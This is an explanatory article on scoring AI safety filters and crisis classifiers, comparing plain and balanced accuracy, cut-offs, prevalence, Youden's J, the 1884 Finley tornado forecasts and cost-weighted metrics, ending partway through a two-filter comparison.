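# Balanced accuracy and plain accuracy in judging AI safety filters

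## What a safety filter does and how its mistakes are counted

A safety filter is a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into classes. It screens messages to or from an AI system and flags those that are harmful or signal a crisis. Companies that run chatbots use filters to catch threats, sexual content about children, requests for help with a crime, and messages from people who may be thinking about suicide.

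Every filter lets some harmful messages pass and flags some harmless ones. Anyone choosing a filter, or checking a company's claim about one, has to weigh both kinds of mistake together. The usual scores weigh them so differently that they can rank the same two filters in opposite order. Much of the vocabulary comes from medical screening, where the American biostatistician Jacob Yerushalmy introduced the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" in 1947. Medical screening has the same problem, since it looks for a rare condition in a mostly healthy population.

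### Where filters sit and what follows a flag

Many filters look at one message at a time. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives developers a free moderation service that can screen the user's message, the model's reply, or both. Its guide to the service lists thirteen categories, including harassment, violence, and self-harm instructions. When the service screens replies, it can flag a chatbot's refusal just because the refusal names the danger in the request. If an application streams the reply as the model writes it, the moderation scores arrive only after the reply is complete, too late to hold back what the user has already read.

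A single message often gives a filter too little information. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request that looks ordinary may mean something else after earlier signs of distress. Those signs are sometimes in a different conversation, so OpenAI has a model write short notes on safety-relevant context, which ChatGPT can use later when a serious concern arises. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, runs a classifier for suicide and self-harm over active conversations on its website. Error counts for a filter that judges messages cannot be compared directly with those for a filter that judges conversations.

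A flag can lead to a block. OpenAI stops unsafe generated images and video in real time, according to its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out anything that might belong to the domain, then has a slower reasoning model review what they picked. A false alarm at the first step may waste little more than computing time. OpenAI recommends that outside developers treat the scores as signals for their application's own policy, not as automatic blocks.

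On Claude's website, the flag brings up a banner with crisis lines. Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm is deliberately broad, so it also detects people who want to help someone else in distress and fiction that centres on suicide. Flagging a novelist who is drafting such a scene is therefore correct for this banner, but it would be a false alarm in a system that alerts a relative. The meaning of "harmful or signals a crisis" varies between products, so a published error rate makes sense only alongside the definition used to measure it.

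ChatGPT has an alerting system. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name a friend or relative in advance. When automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify that person. A small team of trained reviewers then aims to review the case in under an hour, and the notice goes out only if they share the concern. OpenAI acknowledges that a notice may still misjudge what someone is going through. Human review catches some false alarms, but reviewers are scarce. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages.

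A missing alert is hard to interpret because there are so many steps between a message and an alert. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which the nonprofit Common Sense Media published in October 2026, explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to a parent. None of the linked parent accounts received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive history. According to a Reuters report relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), OpenAI replied that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, so most of the tests may have ended before the feature was on. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. The missing alerts don't show whether the classifier made a mistake, since it may have flagged every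 one of those chats and a later step may have failed. Measuring a filter requires comparing its own decision on each message with the right answer.

### Four counts and the rates that come from them

A message is *positive* if it is truly harmful or signals a crisis, and *negative* otherwise. (The terms don't mean good or bad, just as a "positive" medical test is one that finds disease.) In practice, people or some more careful procedure label the messages, and these labels are treated as correct when the filter's mistakes are counted. Each message then falls into one of four cells. The table below uses invented numbers for a filter that has screened 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful.

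| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful (positive)** | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives | 100 |
| **Harmless (negative)** | 198 false positives | 9,702 true negatives | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

A false negative is a *miss* and a false positive is a *false alarm*. All the usual measures are ratios of these four counts.

*Prevalence* is the share of all messages that are positive, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. It describes the traffic, and the filter doesn't affect it.

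*Sensitivity* is the share of positives that the filter flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Computer scientists usually call it recall, and some papers call it the true positive rate. *Specificity* is the share of negatives that the filter lets pass, here 9,702 of 9,900, or 98%. Many papers instead report the false positive rate, which is one minus the specificity, or 2% here.

*Precision*, called positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. The filter flagged 278 messages and 80 of them were harmful, so its precision is 28.8%. A reviewer reading the flagged messages would find that about seven in ten were harmless.

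People often confuse sensitivity and precision because both have the 80 true positives in the numerator. Sensitivity divides by all 100 harmful messages, including the 20 the filter missed, while precision divides by everything the filter flagged. Most of the filter's flags are wrong despite its 98% specificity, because 2% of the 9,900 harmless messages (198) is more than 80% of the 100 harmful ones (80). The gap widens as harmful messages get rarer.

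*F1* folds precision and sensitivity into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

In terms of the counts, F1 equals twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives, the false alarms and the misses. For the invented filter that is 160 / (160 + 198 + 20), or 42.3%. The ordinary average of 28.8% and 80% would be 54.4%, but a harmonic mean stays closer to the lower of its two parts, so a filter cannot make up for poor precision with excellent sensitivity. The formula leaves out the 9,702 true negatives, so F1 would stay the same if the filter correctly let through a million more harmless messages.

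Published results often use F1. For example, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives the larger of two models built for this kind of classification an F1 of 82.9% on one test set of moderation examples and 79.3% on another, ToxicChat. F1 alone does not show which mistakes a filter makes. A filter scores 82.9% if its precision and sensitivity are both 82.9%, but also if it never raises a false alarm and misses 29% of the harmful messages, or if it misses none and 29% of its flags are wrong.

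### The cut-off

The table records the filter's output as a yes or a no. Most filters produce a score first, and someone chooses a *cut-off*, the score above which the filter flags a message. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category, where a higher score means greater confidence, and also provides a yes-or-no flag. Developers who want a different balance can ignore the flag and set their own cut-off. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, a documentation page for software that adds such checks to a chatbot, gives a sample rule under which the chatbot declines to engage if the violence score is above 0.5.

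OpenAI gives the example of a still from a war film that scores above 0.8 for violence. With a threshold of 0.5, the image would trigger a refusal. That may be what the operator of a service for young children wants, but on a site for film students it is a false alarm.

Moving the cut-off trades one kind of mistake for the other. Suppose that the invented filter above used a cut-off of 0.5, and that its owner also tried a lower and a higher one on the same 10,000 messages:

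| Cut-off | Harmful messages flagged (of 100) | Harmless messages flagged (of 9,900) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 990 | 95% | 90% | 8.8% | 16.0% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 198 | 80% | 98% | 28.8% | 42.3% |
| 0.8 | 55 | 33 | 55% | 99.7% | 62.5% | 58.5% |

The model is the same in all three rows; only the cut-off changes. If a report gives sensitivity without specificity, or either one without the cut-off, its results therefore reflect the choice of cut-off as much as the filter. F1 is highest in the bottom row, where the filter misses 45 of the 100 harmful messages. Whether that row is the best depends on how much harm a miss does, which F1 doesn't measure.

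A cut-off can also become outdated. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service and tells developers that rules built on the scores may need recalibration over time. After an upgrade, the same cut-off of 0.5 may flag different content.

### How rare the target is

The invented table assumes that one message in a hundred is harmful, which keeps it readable but is far too high a rate for signs of a mental health crisis. The best-known public estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. For possible signs of emergencies related to psychosis or mania, the estimates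 were 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. At these rates, 10,000 messages would include about five with suicidal indicators and one with signs of psychosis or mania, compared with a hundred positives in the invented table.

The rates per user and per message measure different things. A person counts towards the weekly user rate after a single qualifying conversation, however many ordinary messages they also send. Suppose 1,000 people each send 100 messages in a week, and ten of one person's messages show distress. The rate per user is one in 1,000, or 0.1%, while the rate per message is ten in 100,000, or 0.01%. The message rate is the right prevalence for a filter that judges each message, and the user rate is right for a system that decides once a week whether to flag an account. Neither rate fits a filter that judges whole conversations.

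OpenAI's two suicide figures also use different definitions. The user figure (0.15%) covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure (0.05%) also includes implicit signs and ideation. The share of users would be the same or higher under the broader definition, so dividing one figure by the other gives a ratio with no clear meaning. The categories also cannot safely be added together, because some users and messages show more than one kind of risk.

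A small percentage of a huge user base is still a lot of people. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users that month, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, so 0.15% of them is 1.2 million people.

OpenAI calls these rates its current best estimates and cautions that they "may change materially" as its definitions, its methods and its users' behaviour change. A more serious problem is that finding rare messages in order to count them takes a classifier, which also makes mistakes. Suppose that 0.05% of messages truly show suicidal indicators, and that the counting system finds all of them but also wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless messages. Its specificity would be 99.95%, but it would report a rate of about 0.10%, double the true rate. OpenAI makes a similar point in a footnote about medical tests, noting that if a disease affects one person in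 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The post gives no error rate for the system behind the estimates, so they are best read as orders of magnitude.

Newer rates are hard to find. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users above 900 million but gave no new rates. The May post on context described the high-risk cases as "much rarer" than safe ones but gave no number. In April, an article from the health news site STAT, excerpted in Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI’s mental health threat* (2026), still used the October 2025 percentages. By September 2026, ChatGPT had passed a billion weekly users, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. At the old rate of 0.15%, that would be more than 1.5 million people a week, but both the users and the models have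 changed since OpenAI made the estimate.

Even if the true message rate were ten times OpenAI's figure, well over 99% of messages would show no suicidal indicators, so a filter could be right about nearly every message without detecting any that do. In the invented table, the flag-nothing baseline, an imaginary filter that lets every message pass, classifies 9,900 of 10,000 messages correctly, while the working filter with its cut-off at 0.5 classifies 9,782 correctly. The baseline therefore has the higher plain accuracy, which is the share of all decisions that are right. Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, is much higher for the working filter, but it can be high even when most flags are false alarms. Which single number, if any, distinguishes a good filter from a bad one when nearly all messages are harmless?

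## How the two scores are calculated and when they differ

Plain accuracy and balanced accuracy are both averages of sensitivity and specificity. Plain accuracy weights each rate by the number of messages it is calculated from, so when 99% of messages are harmless, specificity gets 99% of the weight. Balanced accuracy weights the two rates equally. The scores differ only because of these weights, so a reader can calculate the difference for a given filter on a given set of messages.

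### Two ways to average the same rates

In terms of the four counts, plain accuracy is

accuracy = (true positives + true negatives) / all messages

For the invented filter of the previous section, with its cut-off at 0.5, that is (80 + 9,702) / 10,000, or 97.8%.

The number of true positives equals the number of messages times prevalence times sensitivity. In the same way, the number of true negatives equals the number of messages times (1 − prevalence) times specificity. Putting both into the formula and cancelling the number of messages gives

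accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

The invented filter's plain accuracy is 0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 98% = 0.8% + 97.0% = 97.8%. The harmful messages can contribute at most one percentage point to this total, even if the filter classifies all of them correctly.

Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, describes accuracy as a prevalence-weighted average of this kind and objects to it because prevalence varies with how people collect the data. He also shows that accuracy is an average of precision and the share of passed messages that are truly harmless, weighted by the shares of all messages that the filter flags and passes. The flagged and passed shares depend on the cut-off, so accuracy can change with the traffic or the cut-off while the model stays the same.

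Balanced accuracy replaces both weights with one half:

balanced accuracy = ½ × sensitivity + ½ × specificity

The invented filter's balanced accuracy is 89%. Balanced accuracy is the accuracy formula with prevalence set to 50%, so it equals the plain accuracy the filter would have on an evenly split set if its two rates stayed the same. Luque, Carrasco and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of class imbalance in classification performance metrics*, worked out what ten common measures become when the classes are even, and found that accuracy becomes the mean of the two rates. In practice, the rates can change with the test set. Someone who builds an even set from unusually obvious threats will measure a higher sensitivity than the filter has on ordinary ones, and balanced accuracy cannot correct for that.

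Reweighting the messages gives the same score. *Metrics and scoring*, part of the user guide for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, explains that balanced accuracy is plain accuracy with each item weighted by the inverse prevalence of its true class. In the invented set, each harmful message then counts 99 times as much as a harmless one, so the 100 harmful messages have the same total weight as the 9,900 harmless ones. The right decisions add up to 80 × 99 + 9,702 = 17,622 out of a possible 19,800, which is again 89%. One more miss lowers the score by the same amount as 99 more false alarms. That ratio comes from the make-up of the test set and may have little to do with how much harm either mistake does.

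Balanced accuracy can only be calculated on a test set with both harmful and harmless messages, because otherwise one of the two rates has a denominator of zero. Plain accuracy equals sensitivity when all the messages are harmful, and specificity when all are harmless.

### The gap between the scores

Subtracting the second formula from the first gives the gap:

accuracy − balanced accuracy
= (prevalence − ½) × sensitivity + (½ − prevalence) × specificity
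= (prevalence − ½) × (sensitivity − specificity)

For the invented filter, the difference is (0.01 − 0.5) × (0.80 − 0.98) = 0.088, or 8.8 percentage points, between a balanced accuracy of 89% and a plain accuracy of 97.8%. Luque and colleagues give the same expression in other symbols, using an imbalance coefficient equal to (2 × prevalence) − 1.

The product is zero only when one of its factors is zero, so the two scores are equal only when the set is evenly split or the filter's sensitivity equals its specificity. When harmful messages are the minority, plain accuracy is higher than balanced accuracy if the filter's specificity is higher than its sensitivity, and lower if the reverse is true. As harmful messages become very rare, the gap between the scores approaches half the difference between sensitivity and specificity.

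Equal scores don't show that a filter is good. A filter that correctly classifies 60% of harmful messages and 60% of harmless ones scores 60% on both measures, whatever share of the messages is harmful.

The next table shows the invented filter at its three cut-offs, along with three filters that decide without reading the message. Each filter's two rates stay fixed as prevalence changes.

| Filter | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy at 50% prevalence | Accuracy at 5% | Accuracy at 0.1% |
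|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| Flags everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Flags half of all messages at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Invented filter, cut-off 0.8 | 55% | 99.7% | 77.3% | 77.3% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Invented filter, cut-off 0.5 | 80% | 98% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 97.1% | 98.0% |
| Invented filter, cut-off 0.3 | 95% | 90% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 90.0% |

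At 0.1% prevalence, plain accuracy ranks the flag-nothing baseline first, followed by the cut-offs of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Balanced accuracy reverses this order.

The flag-nothing baseline always has a balanced accuracy of 50%, because it gets every negative right and every positive wrong. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) opens with this example, where the baseline has an accuracy of 0.990 and a balanced accuracy of 0.500 on a set with 1% positives. A filter that flags a fixed share of messages at random also has an expected balanced accuracy of 50%. If it flags 10% of all messages, it catches on average 10% of the harmful ones and passes 90% of the harmless ones. These two rates add up to 100% whatever share it flags, so their average is always 50%.

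A filter beats the flag-nothing baseline on plain accuracy only if its true positives outnumber its false alarms, meaning its precision is above 50%. This is because, compared with flagging nothing, each true positive turns a wrong decision into a right one and each false alarm does the reverse. The invented filter had 80 true positives and 198 false alarms at its cut-off of 0.5, so it made 118 fewer right decisions than the baseline. At a prevalence of 0.05%, OpenAI's estimate for messages with suicidal indicators, a filter with 80% sensitivity would need a specificity above 99.96% to beat the baseline. Many useful filters would fall short of that, since a reviewer may be willing to read several harmless messages to find one from a person in danger.

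Someone who has both scores and the prevalence can also run the gap formula backwards and recover the two rates:

sensitivity = balanced accuracy + (accuracy − balanced accuracy) / (2 × prevalence − 1)

specificity = 2 × balanced accuracy − sensitivity

Suppose a company reports 97.8% accuracy and 89.0% balanced accuracy on a set in which 1% of the messages are harmful. Then sensitivity is 89.0 + 8.8 / (−0.98), or about 80%, and specificity is about 98%. As Powers notes, these two rates and the prevalence are enough to calculate every other ratio in the table of four counts, including precision. The method fails on an evenly split set, because the two scores are equal and the formula divides by zero. Near an even split, rounding in the published figures can cause large errors in the result.

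### The tornado forecasts of 1884

Meteorologists had this argument long before anyone built a classifier. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) traces it to J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps. From March to May 1884, Finley forecast twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States were favourable for tornadoes. He counted a favourable forecast as correct if a funnel-shaped cloud appeared in the district during the forecast period, and an unfavourable one if none did. That July he published the percentages of correct forecasts, which were generally above 95%.

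Finley did not print a table of the four counts, but Murphy assembled one from his monthly figures:

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after his paper appeared, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%, without "any study of the meteorological record". Gilbert called Finley's method a "serious fallacy" because it treated predicting a tornado and predicting none as equally difficult.

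Finley got 44 fewer forecasts right than this baseline, because he had 72 false alarms and only 28 hits (true positives). The same rule holds in the monthly figures. His hits outnumbered his false alarms only in the eight-hour forecasts for May, by eight to two, and there he beat the baseline, with 98.6% accuracy against 97.5%.

Balanced accuracy is more favorable to Finley. His sensitivity was 28 of 51, or 54.9%, and his specificity was 2,680 of 2,752, or 97.4%, so his balanced accuracy was 76.1%, against 50% for the baseline. This seems to reflect his skill better, because his forecasts gave information about when tornadoes were more likely, which never forecasting a tornado cannot do. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts but only 0.9% of his other forecasts, so a tornado was about 33 times as likely when he predicted one.

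Gilbert's remedy was to leave out the correct forecasts of no tornado. He divided the hits by all the occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, which gives 28 / 123, or 0.228. Then he corrected for luck. A person who issued 100 tornado forecasts at random would hit about 1.8 of the 51 tornado occasions, and subtracting these hits from both the numerator and the denominator lowers the score to 0.216.

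The philosopher and logician C. S. Peirce replied in November 1884 with a short paper in *Science*, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. As Murphy reconstructs the argument, Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster had made a share *i* of the predictions and someone guessing at random had made the rest. He took *i* as the measure of success.

To see where this leads, let the guesser call a tornado on a share *q* of occasions. When a tornado is coming, the infallible forecaster always calls it and the guesser sometimes does, so the sensitivity of the mixture is *i* + (1 − *i*)*q*. When no tornado is coming, only the guesser raises an alarm, so the false positive rate is (1 − *i*)*q*. Subtracting the second from the first leaves *i* alone:

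*i* = sensitivity − false positive rate = sensitivity + specificity − 1

For Finley, *i* is 0.549 − 0.026, or 0.523. His record looks as though a perfect forecaster had made 52% of the predictions and a guesser who predicted a tornado about one time in eighteen had made the rest. This imaginary mixture gives the scale a meaning, with 0 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect forecasts.

Others were less sure that one number could summarize the quality of forecasts. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed another measure, on which Finley scored 0.142. In 1888 he wrote that Finley had supplied "a striking and, perhaps, much-needed illustration of the worthlessness of such computations". The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen thought Gilbert's and Peirce's measures ingenious but one-sided. He preferred to show what weather had followed each kind of forecast, and doubted that anyone could derive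 a single figure that was above criticism.

Köppen had a point, because Peirce's index is barely affected by Finley's many false alarms. The Australian weather and climate research centre CAWCR notes on its forecast-verification page *Finley Tornados* that the index approaches sensitivity when the event is rare, because correct negatives far outnumber all other outcomes. Finley's index of 0.523 is close to his sensitivity of 0.549, even though 72% of his tornado forecasts were false alarms.

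### Youden's index and other names for the same score

Peirce's formula has had several inventors. According to Murphy, a close relative of it appeared in the Netherlands in 1954 as Kuipers's performance index, and the formula itself returned in 1987 as the "true skill statistic". In medicine it carries the name of the American statistician W. J. Youden. Youden (1950), in *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, started from the observation that an unerring test would pose no statistical problem. Since real tests achieve only partial success, doctors needed an objective way to rate them and to decide whether two tests really differed. His index, usually written J, is

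J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

This is Peirce's *i*, and it is also balanced accuracy on a different scale:

J = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

The invented filter has a balanced accuracy of 0.89 and a J of 0.78, and both numbers describe the same performance. Youden's scale runs from −1 to 1, as Weisstein, in *Youden's J Statistic*, sets out, with 0 for any test whose true and false positive rates are equal. A difference of one point in balanced accuracy is a difference of two points in J, so a reader comparing two published filters has to check which scale each report uses. (When a classifier serves as a judge of how often another model misbehaves, J is also the factor by which its errors shrink a real difference between two models.)

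A negative J, or a balanced accuracy below 50%, means the test does worse than guessing. The textbook chapter *Binary diagnostic tests* observes that swapping the two answers makes such a test useful. For example, a filter with 30% sensitivity and 40% specificity would have 70% and 60% with its output reversed. In a report on a safety filter, a balanced accuracy far below 50% more likely means somebody mixed up the labels.

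The same chapter shows that very different tests can have the same J. A test with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity has a J of 0.6, and so does a test with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Both have a balanced accuracy of 80%. At 0.1% prevalence, however, plain accuracy is about 70% for the first test and 90% for the second, as the gap formula predicts.

"Balanced accuracy" is a later name, from machine learning. It equals one minus the *balanced error rate*, which is the mean of the error rates on the two classes. The balanced error rate was in use by 2003, when the organisers of a machine-learning competition ranked entries partly by it. Guyon, Gunn and colleagues explain in *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge* that they chose it because some of their five datasets had unbalanced classes, particularly one from drug discovery. The winners' balanced error rate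 of 6.84% corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 93.16%. Scikit-learn's documentation for *balanced_accuracy_score* cites a 2010 conference paper by K. H. Brodersen and colleagues with "balanced accuracy" in its title.

Many software reports list balanced accuracy as *macro-averaged recall*, the average of the recall of each class, with every class counted equally. With two classes, this is the average of sensitivity (the recall of the harmful class) and specificity (the recall of the harmless class). In scikit-learn's standard classification report, the recall column shows balanced accuracy in the "macro avg" row. It shows plain accuracy in the "weighted avg" row, because that row weights each class by its number of examples. The F1 score in the "macro avg" row is not balanced accuracy, since F1 also depends on precision.

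Powers calls J *informedness*. He explains it through betting, as the probability that a gambler is placing an informed bet instead of guessing, which is close to Peirce's idea of a share of infallible predictions. He also connects J to the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves. A filter that outputs only yes or no has a single point on this plot. If straight lines join that point to the bottom-left and top-right corners, the area under them is (sensitivity + specificity) / 2.

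A reader needs to know whether an "area under the curve", or AUC, was calculated from scores or from yes-or-no answers. When a filter outputs scores, its AUC covers every possible cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, and it usually differs from balanced accuracy at the one cut-off in use. When a filter gives only yes-or-no answers, its AUC equals its balanced accuracy, so the AUC and the balanced error add up to 100%. The results of the 2003 competition contain both kinds. The winning entry had a balanced error of 6.84% and an AUC of 97.22%, which add up to more than 100%. Another entry had 9.07% and 90.93%, which add up to exactly 100%. That entry came seventh on balanced error but only twenty-ninth on AUC, probably because its AUC came from a single point while many of its rivals had a whole curve.

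| Name in a report | Relation to balanced accuracy (two classes) | Invented filter, cut-off 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-averaged recall | The same | 0.89 |
| AUC calculated from yes-or-no answers | The same | 0.89 |
| Balanced error rate | One minus balanced accuracy | 0.11 |
| Youden's J, informedness, Peirce's index, true skill statistic | Twice balanced accuracy, minus one | 0.78 |
| Balanced accuracy with scikit-learn's "adjusted" option | Twice balanced accuracy, minus one | 0.78 |

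The last row can cause confusion. The scikit-learn function has a setting called "adjusted", off by default, which rescales the result so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier still scores 1. With two classes, this gives J. Two teams could run the function on the same predictions and publish 0.89 with the setting off and 0.78 with it on, both labeled "balanced accuracy".

### More than two classes

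Some filters sort messages into several classes, for instance harmless, threat of violence, and suicidal crisis. Balanced accuracy then becomes the mean of the recalls of all the classes. With K classes, a classifier that gives the same answer every time gets one class entirely right and the others entirely wrong, so it scores 1/K. The adjusted version subtracts this baseline and stretches the result:

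adjusted balanced accuracy = (balanced accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

A raw score of 50% is therefore better than guessing when there are three classes, and it becomes 0.25 after adjustment. With two classes, the same score is no better than guessing and becomes 0.

Multi-class balanced accuracy has the weakness that a class with very few examples influences the score as much as a class with thousands. Suppose a test set of 10,000 messages has 9,900 harmless ones, 95 threats and 5 from people in a suicidal crisis. A classifier that correctly labels 98% of the harmless messages, 80% of the threats and 60% of the crisis messages (three of the five) has a balanced accuracy of 79.3%. Labelling one more crisis message correctly would raise balanced accuracy by 6.7 percentage points, to 86%, but would raise plain accuracy by only 0.01 points. One example changes balanced accuracy by 1/(K × n), where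 K is the number of classes and n is the number of examples in that example's class.

When a filter has many classes, balanced accuracy can hide a complete failure on one of them. If a filter has ten classes and correctly classifies 95% of the messages in nine of them but none in the tenth, its balanced accuracy is still 85.5%. When the tenth class is suicidal crisis, that average is close to useless, and the reader needs the recall for each class and the number of examples it was measured on.

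The multi-class score also counts some mistakes that may not matter, such as labeling a suicidal message as a threat of violence when the filter has still flagged it and a reviewer will see it. For a system that only flags or passes messages, it makes more sense to merge the harmful classes into one and calculate the two-class score. The multi-class formula also assumes that each message has a single true class. Filters such as OpenAI's moderation service can put one message into several categories at once, so they require a separate two-class score for each category.

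Researchers have not settled on one multi-class definition of balanced accuracy, as scikit-learn's documentation notes. The documentation lists two alternatives to scikit-learn's own definition. The first takes the lower of precision and recall for each class and averages those values. The second treats each class in turn as the positive class, averages its sensitivity and specificity, and then averages the results over the classes.

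The choice of definition can change the result a great deal. In the three-class example, suppose the classifier labels every harmful message it gets wrong as harmless and splits its 198 false alarms equally between the two harmful classes. The second alternative then gives about 86% instead of 79.3%, because specificity is nearly always high for a rare class. The first alternative differs from the usual score even with two classes. For the invented filter at a cut-off of 0.5, the lower of precision and recall is precision for the harmful class (28.8%) and recall for the harmless class (98%). Their mean is 63.4%, compared with 89% under the usual definition.

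## Matching the score and the cut-off to the cost of each mistake

Any score that combines misses and false alarms treats one miss as equal to some number of false alarms, even if its formula has no explicit term for this. That number is very different for plain accuracy and balanced accuracy, so anyone who knows roughly how many false alarms a miss is worth in a particular product can check whether either score comes close.

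### The price each score sets

Every wrong decision lowers plain accuracy by the same amount, so its price for a miss is one false alarm. Balanced accuracy weights each message by the inverse prevalence of its true class, so its price is

price of a miss = negatives / positives = (1 − prevalence) / prevalence

In the invented set, where 1% of messages are harmful, balanced accuracy treats one miss as equal to 99 false alarms. That number rises to 999 at a prevalence of 0.1% and to 1,999 at 0.05%, OpenAI's estimate for messages with suicidal indicators. Each miss counts for more as harmful messages get rarer, even though rarity doesn't make a crisis any worse for the person in it.

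The weight balanced accuracy gives to misses and false alarms should be judged by how common harmful messages are in live traffic, not in the test set. If 0.1% of live messages are harmful, one percentage point of sensitivity corresponds to 10 harmful messages in every million, and one point of specificity to 9,990 harmless ones. Balanced accuracy weights the two points equally, so it counts one miss as much as 999 false alarms, whatever the make-up of the test set. This is easy to overlook when the test set is evenly split, because one miss and one false alarm then lower the score equally.

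Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, treats both scores as special cases of *expected cost*, the average cost of a filter's mistakes per message:

expected cost = miss cost × prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) + false-alarm cost × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

If both mistakes cost 1, the expected cost is one minus plain accuracy. If a miss costs 1 / (2 × prevalence) and a false alarm costs 1 / (2 × (1 − prevalence)), the prevalences cancel and the expected cost is one minus balanced accuracy. Other pairs of costs give different scores. Because prevalence is a separate term in the formula, an evaluator can take the miss and false-alarm rates from a test set and the prevalence from live traffic. Ferrer notes that textbooks on statistical learning all cover expected cost, but that machine-learning papers rarely use it outside speech processing.

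An expected cost is hard to interpret on its own, so Ferrer divides it by the expected cost of the best system that always gives the same answer. For a rare target, that system is usually the flag-nothing baseline. In that case, a result above 1 means the operator would do better to switch the filter off.

Another way to account for how serious each mistake is would be to weight the classes. In *Class-Weighted Evaluation Metrics for Imbalanced Data Classification*, Gupta, Tatbul and colleagues (2020) object that balanced accuracy falls short when classes differ in importance, because the rarest class need not be the most important. They instead multiply each class's recall by a weight the user chooses, with the weights adding up to 1, and sum the results. For a filter, this gives *w* × sensitivity + (1 − *w*) × specificity.

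The weight *w* is easy to misjudge because it applies to a whole class and not to a single mistake. The number of false alarms that one miss counts for is *w* / (1 − *w*) times the number under balanced accuracy. Suppose that 0.1% of messages are harmful and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The correct weight on sensitivity is then only 9.1%. Someone who chose 70%, thinking that misses matter more, would be treating one miss as equal to 2,331 false alarms. Gupta and colleagues also offer weights based on rarity, meant for problems such as sorting system logs, where rare errors tend to be the important ones. In a two-class filter at 0.1% prevalence, these weights account for rarity twice, so one miss counts for about a million false alarms. Flagging every message then scores higher than a filter with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

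Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, avoid this trap by attaching the weight to each message. In their *weighted accuracy*, each positive counts as many times as the price of a miss and each negative counts once:

weighted accuracy = (price × true positives + true negatives) / (price × positives + negatives)

They prove that the filter with the highest weighted accuracy also has the lowest total cost, provided that all misses cost the same and all false alarms cost the same. In their example, 20% of the items are positive and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A classifier that always answers "negative" has a plain accuracy of 80% and a weighted accuracy of about 30%. Another, with 75% sensitivity and 62.5% specificity, has a plain accuracy of 65% and a weighted accuracy of 71%. Choosing by plain accuracy gives the wrong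 classifier here because the costs are unequal. Lombardo and colleagues point out that always predicting the larger class is not wrong in itself, and if the costs were equal, the first classifier would be the better choice.

### Two filters at different prices

Suppose a company has to choose between two filters. Filter P has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99.9%. Filter Q has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. Q wins easily on balanced accuracy, with 96.5% against 79.95%. On plain accuracy the winner depends on prevalence. Q's accuracy minus P's is

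prevalence × (0.95 − 0.60) − (1 − prevalence) × (0.999 − 0.98)

Setting this to zero gives the prevalence at which plain accuracy switches from one filter to the other:

crossover prevalence = difference in specificity / (difference in specificity + difference in sensitivity) = 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.35) = 5.1%

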